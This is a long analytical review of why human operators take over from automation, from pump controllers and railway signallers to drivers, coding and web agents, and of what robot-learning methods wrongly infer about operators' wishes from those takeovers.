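reliability of difference = (average reliability − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

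Reliability is the share of the variance that reflects real differences between people, and *r* is the correlation between the two ratings. Suppose each rating has a reliability of 0.8 and they correlate at .3, close to the .32 that Patton found between trust and self-confidence in the second experiment. The difference between the ratings then has a reliability of 0.71. That much random error would reduce a true correlation of .38 to the .32 in Patton's third experiment. Without the error, the difference would account for about 14% of the variance instead of 10%, so random error explains only a little of the rule's weakness.

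Patton tried to avoid subtraction by having people rate their agreement with two statements, "The automation is better than me at this task" and the reverse. The combined answers correlated with use at only .24, so asking for the comparison directly worked no better than calculating it. People may find the comparison hard to make, or trust may also include other judgments, such as whether the automation will cope with unfamiliar situations.

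The other problem is that trust minus self-confidence would correlate with use even if only self-confidence affected it, so the correlation doesn't show whether both ratings matter. The management researcher Jeffrey Edwards recommended entering the two ratings separately into a regression, so that each gets its own estimated weight. Patton did this in the third experiment. Each point of trust multiplied the odds of using the aid by about 1.5, and each point of self-confidence multiplied them by about 0.6.

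Those effects are in opposite directions and similar in size, as using the difference between trust and self-confidence requires, and the gap in size is well within the margin of error. But when Patton added the number of ships to the regression, self-confidence still predicted use and trust no longer did. Patton concludes that it is unclear whether the difference predicts use better than self-confidence alone. In the third experiment as a whole, self-confidence explained about 8% of the variance and the difference about 10%, so measuring trust as well improved the prediction very little.

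Self-confidence looks like a weaker predictor of use when the second experiment and the separate conditions of the third are included. The table shows how each measure correlated with use.

| Experiment and condition | Trust | Self-confidence | Trust minus self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, all conditions | .25 | −.08 | .27 |
| Third, 2 ships | −.21 | −.30 | .05 |
| Third, 15 ships | .16 | −.18 | .31 |
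| Third, 28 ships | .31 | −.09 | .28 |
| Third, all conditions | .12 | −.28 | .32 |

Self-confidence alone predicted almost nothing in the second experiment and with 28 ships. In both cases, trust did about as well as the difference. With 2 ships, self-confidence was the best predictor and trust had the wrong sign. Each of these three rows is based on only about 40 to 50 people, so a correlation could easily be off by .2 or more. But nothing here suggests that researchers can safely drop either rating.

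Which rating predicts best may depend partly on what the experimenter varies. Wiczorek and Meyer gave people aids of very different quality but the same manual task, so their trust could be expected to differ more than their confidence. Patton changed the number of ships, which had a large effect on self-confidence and almost none on trust. In Colombatto and colleagues' first study of event planning, the two ratings varied freely and mattered about equally. Drzakowski's results are harder to explain this way, because the thesis experiment was designed to change both trust and self-efficacy, but only trust had an effect.

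### Confidence without skill

People who follow the rule can still choose badly if they misjudge their own skill. In the third experiment, Patton compared people's self-confidence with how well they did without the aid. Patton reports the correlation as .34 in the results section but .20 in the discussion, so self-confidence accounted for about 12% or 4% of the variance in actual performance, depending on which figure is correct.

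People did notice large changes in difficulty. Their self-confidence fell when the number of ships rose from 2 to 15. But it stayed about the same when the number rose to 28, even though their accuracy fell from 56% to 49%. In the warehouse, students' self-confidence also hadn't fallen when they dispatched fewer trucks on time.

This helps explain why unaided skill so often fails to predict use of an aid. In Patton's second experiment, the correlation between the two was effectively zero (.007). With 20 other ships on the screen, people identified the hostile ship and its behaviour 16% of the time without the aid and 35% of the time with it. They still left the aid off in 37% of their choices.

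Feedback did not prevent this. The program told participants after every trial whether their answer was correct, but when an answer was wrong, it didn't show whether the aid had been wrong too. To judge how much the aid helped, they would have had to remember and compare their scores with and without it while keeping track of up to 20 ships. Wiczorek and Meyer's students, who had a simpler task, used the good aid better when they received feedback. Feedback made no difference to students with the poor aid, who kept following it and were less accurate as a result.

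## Takeovers at work: signallers, pilots, drivers and users of AI agents

Patton's participants could only turn an aid on or off. Railway signallers can also leave the automation running and overrule it for a single train, which takes a few seconds. An observer who checked only whether the automation was on would miss nearly all of these small takeovers.

### Overruling the automation one train at a time

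On parts of the British rail network, a system called Automatic Route Setting (ARS) sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. A signaller monitors it and tries to minimise delays. The signaller can switch ARS off completely or for one section of track, or set a route before ARS does.

In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes at a time and recorded every five seconds what each was doing. All had used ARS for at least five years. On average, they spent 48% of the time only monitoring and 9% intervening. Another 22% was "quiet time", when they read newspapers, chatted or made tea. A typical intervention lasted about 8 seconds, which works out to about 60 interventions in 90 minutes.

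Most signallers considered ARS less competent than themselves, but only one chose to work without it. If they had applied Lee and Moray's rule to the system as a whole, most would have switched it off. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers still see ARS as a useful aid.

The rule could still hold for individual trains. The signallers all agreed that ARS performs well when trains run normally, but strongly disagreed that it does during disruption. A signaller might trust ARS with a punctual train and prefer their own judgment for a late one. The questionnaire covered ARS in general, so it can't show whether signallers weighed ARS against their own judgment for each train.

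Balfe and colleagues compared signallers at the same workstation, where traffic was nearly identical, to find out who intervened most. They sorted the signallers into low, medium and high groups for each activity, then compared the questionnaire answers of the low and high groups. The low-intervention group had 8 signallers and the high-intervention group had 5. The low and high quiet-time groups had 7 each.

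| Statement about ARS | Low or high intervention | Low or high quiet time |
|---|---|---|
| I understand how it works | Low agreed more | No clear difference |
| I understand why it makes its decisions | Low agreed more | No clear difference |
| It is easy to understand what it does | No clear difference | High agreed more |
| It tells me what it intends to do | Low agreed more | No clear difference |
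| It is very unpredictable | High agreed more | No clear difference |
| It functions as it is supposed to | Low agreed more | No clear difference |
| It will cope even where I have no reason to expect it | Low agreed more | No clear difference |
| It is right when I am unsure of its decision | No clear difference | High agreed more |
| I trust it | Low agreed more | No clear difference |
| It is competent (three statements) | No clear difference | No clear difference |

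Signallers who intervened less trusted ARS more, as the laboratory experiments suggest. But how much signallers monitored was unrelated to any of their answers, whereas Muir and Moray's operators watched the pump more closely when they trusted it less.

Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than competence in real safety-critical systems, but the evidence for this ranking is weak. They compared answers to 19 statements for three activities, and about three of these 57 comparisons would probably look significant by chance. They found nine, so there is probably a real pattern, but with groups this small, which statements reached significance could easily be due to chance. Signallers also largely agreed about when ARS is competent, so the competence statements could do little to distinguish the groups. ARS's poor handling of disruption could be a major reason why signallers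 intervene, even if it doesn't explain why some intervene more than others.

Understanding could still plausibly matter, because ARS doesn't show which route it will set next. A signaller who can't predict the route may set it by hand to be sure. The effect could also run the other way, because signallers who often act first see less of what ARS would have done and so learn less about it.

Balfe and colleagues describe the interventions as disuse, but they didn't measure whether trains would have run better without them. Some interventions may have prevented delays, and others may have set the same route ARS was about to set. One signaller intervened very differently on two days at the same workstation, although trains ran smoothly on both. Observing a signaller on one day is therefore a poor way to judge how much they rely on the system.

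### A pilot in a hurry

*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A pilot on board or on the ground could take manual control. The researchers, several of whom work for the company that built the system, reviewed about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023.

They assume that a pilot takes over when trust falls below the level the situation requires, which they call the trust threshold. This differs from Gao and Lee's switching threshold, which is how strongly an operator must prefer the other mode before changing to it. The trust threshold was low during taxiing, because little could go wrong. It rose during take-off, when the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the system, and was highest during landing.

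Pilots still sometimes took over during taxiing, although the engineers thought the system was performing as designed. It accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot would, and pilots sometimes preferred to taxi by hand when the test had another purpose. In Wang and colleagues' example, the pilot's trust stays fairly stable, but impatience raises the takeover threshold above it.

Nobody recorded trust during the flights. Two pilots and three engineers estimated it afterwards from cockpit videos and flight data, based partly on when and how often the pilot had disengaged the autopilot. Their estimates therefore aren't independent evidence that low trust led to takeovers. They estimated the threshold in the same way, and if both trust and the threshold can be adjusted freely, the model can fit almost any takeover. The observation that pilots taxied by hand because the system was too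 slow for them doesn't depend on the model, and is more useful.

The tests also included flights in which engineers measured the aircraft's stability by making it pitch, roll and turn at different speeds. Pilots tolerated larger and faster movements when they made them by hand, even though they knew the system could control the aircraft more finely. Wang and colleagues attribute this to lower trust caused by the rollercoaster-like motion and the feeling of not being in control. A prediction based on which the pilots thought more capable, themselves or the system, would therefore have been wrong.

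### Drivers

Researchers who study driving have measured trust while people were using the automation or soon after. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) studied a simulated car that drives itself but requires the driver to take back control in certain situations. When the drive was riskier, participants reported lower trust, monitored the car more and took over more often.

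The low-risk drive always came before the high-risk one, so some of the difference between them could be due to practice or tiredness. A third drive included an automation failure, after which trust fell immediately but later recovered fully. By contrast, in Lee and Moray's first experiment, trust had not fully recovered after the pump improved.

Under Lee and Moray's rule, more risk does not necessarily lead to more takeovers, because a dangerous road could lower drivers' confidence in themselves as much as their trust in the car, leaving the difference between the two unchanged. Takeovers may have risen because drivers thought the car would cope worse than they would, or because they wanted to be in control when a mistake could be serious.

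For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's driving automation on real roads. Many of the drivers' reasons for taking over concerned what the car could do. They expected it to fail, saw it steer erratically or run a red light, or thought it unsuitable for bad weather or an unusual road. They also took over because of other people, such as when a passenger was uncomfortable, another driver was angry, or they felt embarrassed by what the car was doing.

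A driver who trusts the car to reach its destination safely may still switch off the automation out of embarrassment. Interviews are good for discovering reasons like this, but they can't show how often each one leads to a takeover. A survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, described in the editorial *Trust in Automated Vehicles*, gives some indication. Drivers said they disengaged partial automation more often because they didn't trust it than because they were bored or sleepy.

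The editorial also describes an experiment by Payre and colleagues in which the car's screen failed, apparently because of a cyberattack. Drivers took control, and they drove worse afterwards. This resembles Muir and Moray's finding that a faulty display lowered trust in a pump even though its control worked properly.

In another experiment, by Britten and colleagues, people rarely intervened when the car safely swerved or braked to avoid a hazard, which the editorial interprets as a sign of high trust. That could be right, but such a manoeuvre may be over before a surprised driver can react, in which case the lack of takeovers would be weak evidence of trust.

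### Coding agents: more approval and more interruption

People who use AI agents also have to decide when to step in. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files, edits code and runs commands on a user's instructions. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking, and they can interrupt it while it works.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how these choices vary with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the work that the agent does between one user message and the next.)

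Experienced users give the agent more freedom than beginners do but also interrupt it more, so an interruption does not necessarily show distrust. Anthropic explains this pattern as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check actions beforehand, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

For example, suppose an agent makes a bad move in 8 of every 100 turns, and two users notice all of them. The beginner rejects five at the approval prompt and interrupts the agent for the other three. The experienced user has turned approval off and interrupts all eight times. The experienced user's interruption rate is almost three times the beginner's, although both object to the same moves.

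Longer turns could also raise the interruption rate. If a user has a 1% chance of interrupting each action, they will interrupt about 5% of turns with five actions and 11% of turns with twelve. Those turn lengths come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which found that a novice's message typically led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve. However, the report rates expertise by how well a person understands the task at hand, not by how often they have used Claude Code.

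A different measure can show the opposite trend. Among Anthropic staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures are interventions per session over time, whereas the 5% and 9% are rates of interruption per turn at different levels of experience.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the published averages don't show that the same people both approve more and interrupt more. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who dislike the agent may stop using it before they reach 750 sessions. Both behaviours also depend on the product, because new users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

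Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to do the next step personally, and in 5% the requirements had changed. Anthropic lists only common reasons, so the figures don't add up to 100%. Claude inferred these reasons from transcripts, and the users may have had others.

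Most of these interruptions are also not takeovers in the strict sense, because the user stops the agent to redirect it. A pump operator who distrusts the controller has to set the speed by hand, but someone who distrusts a coding agent can explain the problem and let it try again. A user can therefore interrupt the agent often and still do almost none of the work.

### When approval becomes a habit

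Users' approvals, like their interruptions, are weak evidence of how much they trust an agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the requests to carry out individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Most of the individual actions were probably harmless, which would explain much of the difference, but users may also have stopped reading the requests.

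Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced one on-screen request with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but the decline within sessions suggests that repetition also contributed to the low refusal rate.

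From August 2026, new sessions on several Claude Code plans started by default in a mode where an automated check reviews each action so the user doesn't have to. In the same experiment, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The mode also makes it harder to infer trust from a user's behaviour, because users may have kept the default without deciding to trust the agent, and they can't refuse requests they never see.

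Under Lee and Moray's rule, people choose between automation and manual control by comparing their trust with their self-confidence, but outside a laboratory they can also give up. In Anthropic's June report, people rated as novices abandoned 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Novices may have had little trust in the agent by that point and little ability to do the work by hand.

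### Stepping in on web agents

Researchers can more easily identify why people step in by asking them. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each complete 20 tasks with an AI agent that operates websites. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a flight within a budget, and participants chose the other ten. They could pause the agent and do some of the steps themselves. On the shared tasks, the agent took about seven steps on average and the person took 1.6.

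People often stepped in because the agent had made a mistake or was repeating the same useless action. Sometimes they found it was doing something they didn't want. One person asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and only thought about the brand after seeing what the agent was choosing. People also helped with drop-down menus and other parts of websites that the agent couldn't handle. Some took over before anything had gone wrong, especially when a mistake would be hard to undo or the agent had failed at the same task before.

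Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by when they stepped in, how much they did and whether they gave control back. One group hardly ever stepped in. Another stepped in late and usually finished the task by hand. A third stepped in often and passed control back and forth with the agent, and the fourth made brief corrections and then let it continue. The researchers chose the number of groups, and with 20 people the boundaries could easily shift. But the differences resemble the individual biases in Lee's model of the pump operators, some of whom favoured manual control regardless of their latest ratings.

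Guo and colleagues also trained language models to predict, before each step, whether the person would intervene. The best model was right 85.3% of the time, the same as a program that always predicts no intervention. Its published scores imply that it correctly predicted 8 of the 37 interventions in the test data and raised 8 false alarms. The model's input included the web page, the history of the task and the agent's next action, but no ratings of trust or self-confidence. Such ratings might have helped, although the toothpaste example suggests that some interventions depend on preferences that people haven't yet formed.

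### Three ways to choose badly

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three errors that lead people to misuse or disuse automation. In a recognition error, the operator doesn't realise that both automatic and manual control are available. In an appraisal error, the operator considers both but misjudges how well one of them would work. In an action error, the operator knows which option would probably give the better result but chooses the other.

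Lee and Moray's rule deals mainly with appraisal. An operator who overrates their own skill and takes over has compared manual and automatic control and misjudged one of them. Patton's participants who left a helpful aid off may have done this. An operator who makes a recognition error doesn't compare the options. The pump operators who stayed on manual while their plant failed might have made this kind of error, if they had stopped thinking of automatic control as an option. A user who approves the fiftieth request without reading it is in a similar position, though they know in principle that they could refuse.

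Action errors are the hardest to demonstrate, because a researcher has to rule out a mistaken belief. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, tried to rule this out by telling participants how many errors they and an automated device had made. One group then chose whether to rely on their own performance or on the device, while the other group chose between another person and the device.

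People whose own performance was at stake were less likely to rely on the device, whether it was better or worse than they were. The researchers call this a John Henry effect, after the steel driver of American folklore who raced a steam drill. It suggests that people can prefer their own work to a machine's even when they know how well each has performed. However, some participants might have expected to do better next time, which would be an appraisal error rather than a preference.

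### Beliefs, control and circumstances

These distinctions help to sort the takeovers in the field studies. Some people take over because they believe they would do better than the automation, as when a Tesla driver expects the car to mishandle a snowy road or a signaller expects ARS to send the wrong train first. Such a takeover is an appraisal error only if the belief is wrong.

Other takeovers come from a wish to be in control. The test pilots on the stability flights knew that the system could handle the aircraft more precisely, but preferred to make the violent movements themselves. Bainbridge's night-shift operators, who switched to manual when no manager was present, may be another example. Such a takeover can be an action error when judged only by task performance, but it may be sensible if being in control reduces the pilot's stress and the pilot cares about that.

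The impatient pilot's takeover is harder to classify. The system taxied as designed, and the pilot probably didn't doubt that it would reach the runway but wanted to get there faster. The web user who objected to the toothpaste was in a similar position. Both stepped in because the machine's goal differed from theirs, so their decisions reflect what they wanted more than how capable they thought it was.

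Circumstances such as the effort of switching can also prompt or prevent a takeover when beliefs and wishes stay the same. A signaller can correct ARS in 8 seconds and leave it running, so even a slight preference for a different route may be enough to prompt a correction. An operator who has to take over a whole process would need a stronger reason. This could explain why the signallers intervened so often, while Gao and Lee needed a substantial switching threshold to reproduce the behaviour of operators in the juice plant.

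Patton found no clear evidence in the warehouse that operators leave more to the automation when they are busy, though this might be expected. On the railway, disruption makes signallers busier and also makes ARS less competent. Signallers rarely switch ARS off completely, and when they do it is generally during extreme disruption, so they take on the most manual work when they are already busiest. They probably switch it off because it can't cope, but someone who looked only at workload and takeovers might conclude that being busy makes people reject automation.

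Responsibility can have a similar effect to risk. A driver has to answer to passengers and other road users for what the car does, and a web user has to live with an agent's mistaken purchase if it can't be undone. Either might therefore step in earlier than comparing their own ability with the machine's would suggest.

Sometimes the automation, rather than the operator, starts the switch to manual control. Tesla's automation can disengage when it detects that the driver isn't paying attention, and Claude Code often stops to ask a question. These switches would look like takeovers in a log that records only who was in control, even if the person would have been happy for the machine to continue.

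## What AI learners infer from takeovers, and how operators' beliefs can mislead them

A robot that learns from its supervisor usually works from a similar log. The log records what the robot was doing, when the person took over and what they did next, but not whether they trusted the robot or felt able to do better. The designer of a learning method therefore has to assume something about what operators believe when they take over. These assumptions are easy to miss because they are often built into a formula or a rule for labelling data.

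### What the methods assume about the operator

An AI learner can copy whatever the person does after taking over. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *HG-DAgger* to teach a car to weave between obstacles on a two-lane road. A human driver took control when the car seemed to be in an unsafe position, steered it back to safety and pressed a button to return control. The car learned the new manoeuvres only from what the driver did during these recoveries. The method assumes that the driver can recognise danger and knows how to get out of it. Kelly and colleagues say that it doesn't suit tasks where people can't spot danger quickly.

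They also used the takeovers to set a safety limit. At each takeover, they recorded how much several trained versions of the driving program disagreed about what to do. They set the limit at the average of the last quarter of these records, and treated the finished car as unsafe wherever the disagreement was higher. A nervous driver who takes over early would tend to make this limit too low, and one who trusts the car too much would tend to make it too high.

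The method in *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) doesn't require a skilled operator. It gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before each takeover and 0 for every other step, then uses reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and learns to favour those that lead to higher reward. The paper's example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to slam on the brakes, while one that learned from the penalty would learn to avoid getting into that position. The method assumes that operators tend to step in when the robot really is doing badly, so they need to judge the robot well even if they drive poorly.

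Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, also learn from the periods when the person does nothing. They trained a one-tenth-scale model car and labelled its driving as bad for the last 15 steps before a takeover, about three metres, and as good enough before that. They treated the driver's own actions as better than the alternatives. This labelling assumes that the driver takes over as soon as the car's driving stops being good enough, and never before.

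On a sharp corner, using the quiet periods made the car drive more smoothly, but it needed 1,120 recorded steps to learn to avoid collisions, compared with 560 under Kelly and colleagues' method. The car that had learned only from recoveries kept weaving jerkily, as if it were always recovering from something. Spencer and colleagues left the effect of the driver's trust for future work.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a person who switches a robot off reveals a preference for stopping over what the robot was about to do:

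P(switch off) = e^(*β* × reward of stopping) / (e^(*β* × reward of stopping) + e^(*β* × reward of continuing))

The number *β* describes how reliably the person picks the better option. The formula calculates the reward of continuing from the path the robot had planned, so it assumes that the person knows the plan. If the person thought the robot was about to hit a wall when it was about to turn, the robot compares the takeover with the turn instead of with the crash the person expected.

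Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the person's expectations explicitly:

P(takeover) = Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − effort)

The function Φ turns any number into a probability along an S-shaped curve much like Lee and Moray's. The robot's action here is the one the person *thinks* it will take, because people usually have to decide before they see what the robot does. The robot estimates these expectations while it learns the task.

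Of these methods, this one is closest to Lee and Moray's rule, and its effort term works somewhat like Gao and Lee's switching threshold. The method allows the operator to be wrong about what the robot will do. However, it takes the value of each action from the true reward and adds some noise to the person's choice of action. The formula therefore cannot represent an operator who greatly overrates their own skill. Korkmaz and Bıyık's simulated operators also got their expectations from recordings of the robot's behaviour, so those expectations were probably close to correct. With 15 practice runs on each of four simulated tasks, the method matched or beat every method they compared it with.

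Some newer methods infer even more from each takeover. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), the operator sees a forecast of where the machine is heading before deciding whether to step in. If they step in, the program records their action as better than the machine's, both in the current state and in every later state of the forecast. Showing the forecast should make people less likely to misjudge the machine's plan, but if someone takes over by mistake, the program learns many false comparisons instead of one.

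According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), an earlier method called Sirius treats takeovers both as corrections and as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot, and uses them to weight the robot's recorded experience. This approach takes trust to be a judgment of how the robot behaved. But Lee and Moray's operators could lose trust in a controller for good or bad reasons, and a takeover looks the same in either case.

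### When people actually step in

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these assumptions with what people did. Eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three handling tasks, and took over when they wanted to. The researchers separately trained a program to do each task well, and used it to estimate how good each action was and how close the robot was to success at each moment.

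The robot's last action before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times, but people tended to step in after its progress toward success had stalled or reversed. Penalizing the step just before a takeover would therefore often punish an action no worse than usual, although reinforcement learning passes some of the penalty back to earlier steps.

This is roughly what Gao and Lee's model would predict, because in that model, trust reflects a stretch of recent performance, not a single moment. But people who react slowly would produce a similar pattern, and Teegavarapu and colleagues didn't measure trust or self-confidence.

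They also found that people's corrections were worse than their demonstrations of the same tasks. After training, the robot usually preferred actions that differed from people's corrections, and its actions had higher estimated values. People and the robot both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, so the researchers think the two had often settled on different ways of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. Someone who would grasp from the left might easily mistake a good approach from the right for the start of a failure.

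The researchers then built a simulated operator that tends to intervene when recent progress is too slow. It ranked six learning methods in the same order as real people's takeovers did, a closer match than a simulated operator that reacts to single bad actions. However, the real ranking came from four people and two tasks, and the researchers had tuned the simulated operator on human data.

Robots using Luo and colleagues' method failed to learn with these four people in the time allowed. The method had worked very well with simulated operators who stepped in whenever an action looked poor. More time might have helped, but the result suggests it isn't enough to test a method only on operators who behave as it assumes.

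### Different wishes, identical takeovers

Suppose *M* is what an operator expects manual control to be worth, and *A* is what they expect automatic control to be worth. Then:

P(takeover) = *F*(*M* − *A*)

where *F* is any function that rises as the difference grows. This is Lee and Moray's rule with trust and self-confidence expressed as expected results. Both *M* and *A* depend on what the operator believes will happen *and* on how much they care about it. The learner sees only the takeovers, so it can't separate the two without further information.

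For example, suppose the temperature in the pasteurization plant drops, and the controller will let two under-heated litres through before it recovers. Taking over would prevent this, but the operator would lose 10 points through effort and lost output. The first operator counts each under-heated litre as a loss of 6 points and correctly expects two, so he expects to lose 12 points if he leaves the controller on. The second operator counts each litre as a loss of only 1 point but wrongly expects twelve, so he also expects to lose 12. Both therefore expect to be 2 points better off by taking over, and they take over equally often.

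A learner that assumes the operators' beliefs are accurate will infer that both count each under-heated litre as a loss of 6 points. Observing more temperature dips won't correct this if the second operator always expects six times as many under-heated litres as there will be, because the two will behave identically whether the dip is large or small.

The mistake matters when the learner acts on its conclusion. Suppose it can run the pump more slowly, which keeps one litre from being under-heated but loses 3 points of output. The first operator gains 3 points and the second loses 2. The same problem arises if an operator overrates their manual skill, which raises *M* instead of lowering *A*.

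*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) generalizes this with a "belief function", which takes what a person observes and assigns a probability to each course of events the AI might be following. The person then evaluates the average of those possibilities, weighted by how likely they seem, instead of what the AI is really doing. A learner that assumes the wrong belief function will treat the person's misunderstanding as a preference.

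### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

The pump example involves only one kind of mistake, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) allow for every kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their "planner" is whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. They ask whether someone who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could work out that person's reward.

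Behaviour alone provably cannot rule out any reward. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because one can choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. A learner could therefore predict every takeover perfectly and still be completely wrong about what the operator wants.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, since a planner that ignores the reward seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work. Consider an operator who always takes over when the temperature sags. The sensible explanation is that they want safe milk and have doubts about the controller, along with a detailed account of how those doubts arise. But there are several others:

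- The operator wants nothing, and takes over out of pure habit.
- The operator wants to take over when the temperature sags, for its own sake, and does so perfectly rationally.
- The operator wants spoiled milk, and always does the opposite of what would produce it.

The first two are simpler than the sensible explanation because they don't have to describe how the operator reasons. The last is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only reverses the goal and the way the operator pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. They argue informally that the sensible explanation is more complicated, because human biases are hard to describe precisely.

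They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which it can't get from behaviour alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also argues that many pairs of rewards and planners explain the same behaviour unless the researcher assumes how rewards lead to actions.

In practice, any designer would have the learner assume that operators don't want spoiled milk, which is surely correct. But this assumption doesn't help the learner distinguish an operator who cares a lot about under-heating from one who expects more of it than actually occurs. Both have ordinary wishes, and a designer has no obvious reason to rule out either in advance. Mistaken trust is therefore a much smaller problem than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but in some ways a more awkward one.

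### The robot in the corridor

Suppose a delivery robot sometimes uses a narrow corridor. An operator who dislikes this has an 80% chance of taking over each time, and an operator who doesn't mind has a 10% chance. The robot starts with a 50% probability that its operator dislikes the corridor.

An operator who dislikes the corridor is eight times as likely to take over as one who doesn't, so each takeover multiplies the odds of dislike by eight. Starting from even odds, three takeovers bring them to 512 to 1, a 99.8% probability that the operator dislikes the corridor. That would be a good reason to route the robot another way.

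Now suppose that half of all operators distrust the robot, whether or not they dislike the corridor. They expect it to hit the wall, and take over with chance 0.8 whatever they want. The chance of three takeovers in a row is then:

if the operator dislikes the corridor: 0.8³ = 0.512

if the operator doesn't mind it: ½ × 0.1³ + ½ × 0.8³ = 0.2565

The odds are now only about two to one, so the chance that the operator dislikes the corridor is 67%.

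| Takeovers in a row | Chance of dislike if nobody distrusts the robot | Chance of dislike if half distrust it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 89% | 64% |
| 2 | 98% | 66% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 67% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 67% |

However many takeovers the robot sees, the odds that its operator dislikes the corridor never rise above two to one. After a long run of takeovers, the robot can be almost sure that its operator is the kind of person who takes over often. But that group includes everyone who dislikes the corridor and half of those who don't, so the people in it who dislike the corridor outnumber the rest by two to one.

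The first calculation goes wrong because it counts each takeover as new evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* combines evidence this way, multiplying the probabilities of the choices on the assumption that they are independent once the reward is known. But an operator who distrusted the robot on Monday probably still distrusts it on Tuesday, so all three takeovers may come from one mistaken belief.

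### Silence from too much trust

An operator who trusts a robot too much may leave it alone when it does something they wouldn't want, perhaps because they assume it has a good reason. Suppose that half of the corridor operators trust the robot too much, instead of too little, and take over with chance 0.1 even if they dislike the corridor. If the robot passes through three times without a takeover, a learner that ignores overtrust will be 98.9% sure that the operator doesn't mind. The correct figure is 66%, and again the odds that the operator doesn't mind never rise above two to one.

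Learning methods differ in how much an operator's failure to intervene can mislead them. Kelly and colleagues ignore what happens when the operator does nothing, so their method can't treat inaction as approval, but their car also learns nothing from mistakes the driver lets pass. Spencer and colleagues label all but the last steps before a takeover as good enough, and Korkmaz and Bıyık treat a decision not to intervene as a sign that the robot was doing well enough.

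The penalty that Luo and colleagues use gives an unnoticed fault a score of 0, the same as perfect behaviour. The robot learns to avoid takeovers, so it learns to behave well only if operators catch its faults. If an operator watches the robot closely in the corridor but not in the loading bay, the penalty won't train it to be careful in the loading bay.

This could easily happen with AI agents. In Anthropic's test, most of the paid testers let a clearly dangerous command through. A learner that took their approvals at face value would have counted such commands as acceptable.

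### Copying an overconfident operator

Under Lee and Moray's rule, an operator who overrates their own skill will sometimes take over from a robot that was doing better than they can. A learner that copies the correction then gets worse. Patton found that people's self-confidence was only weakly related to their performance, so such takeovers are probably not rare.

Luo and colleagues' simulations show that copying an unskilled operator can make a robot perform worse. In one task, a robot hand had to turn a pen to a chosen position. A program trained only on stored demonstrations succeeded 54% of the time. Copying corrections from a skilled simulated operator raised its success rate to 73%, while copying a very unskilled one lowered it to 29%. With the same unskilled operator, Luo and colleagues' own method, which penalises the step before a takeover, achieved 64%.

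Overconfident operators may also supply a disproportionate share of the data. Suppose two operators each supervise 100 runs, and the overconfident one takes over in 40 while the other takes over in 10. The overconfident operator then supplies four-fifths of the takeovers. A designer who collects takeovers from many people could end up training mainly on data from the operators who most overestimate their skill.

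Several recent methods do not treat corrections as good examples. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, assumes that takeover recordings vary in quality, and notes that a poor match at handover can make the robot's gestures jump. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses takeovers as reference signals to guide learning rather than as demonstrations. Teegavarapu and colleagues add a small bonus for the actions people take during a takeover, which encourages the robot to try similar actions without forcing it to keep them.

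These methods should limit the harm from a clumsy correction. But an overconfident operator is also wrong to step in. The robot may have been doing well, and a learner that discounts the correction can still infer that the robot needed correcting.

### Blaming a robot that has already improved

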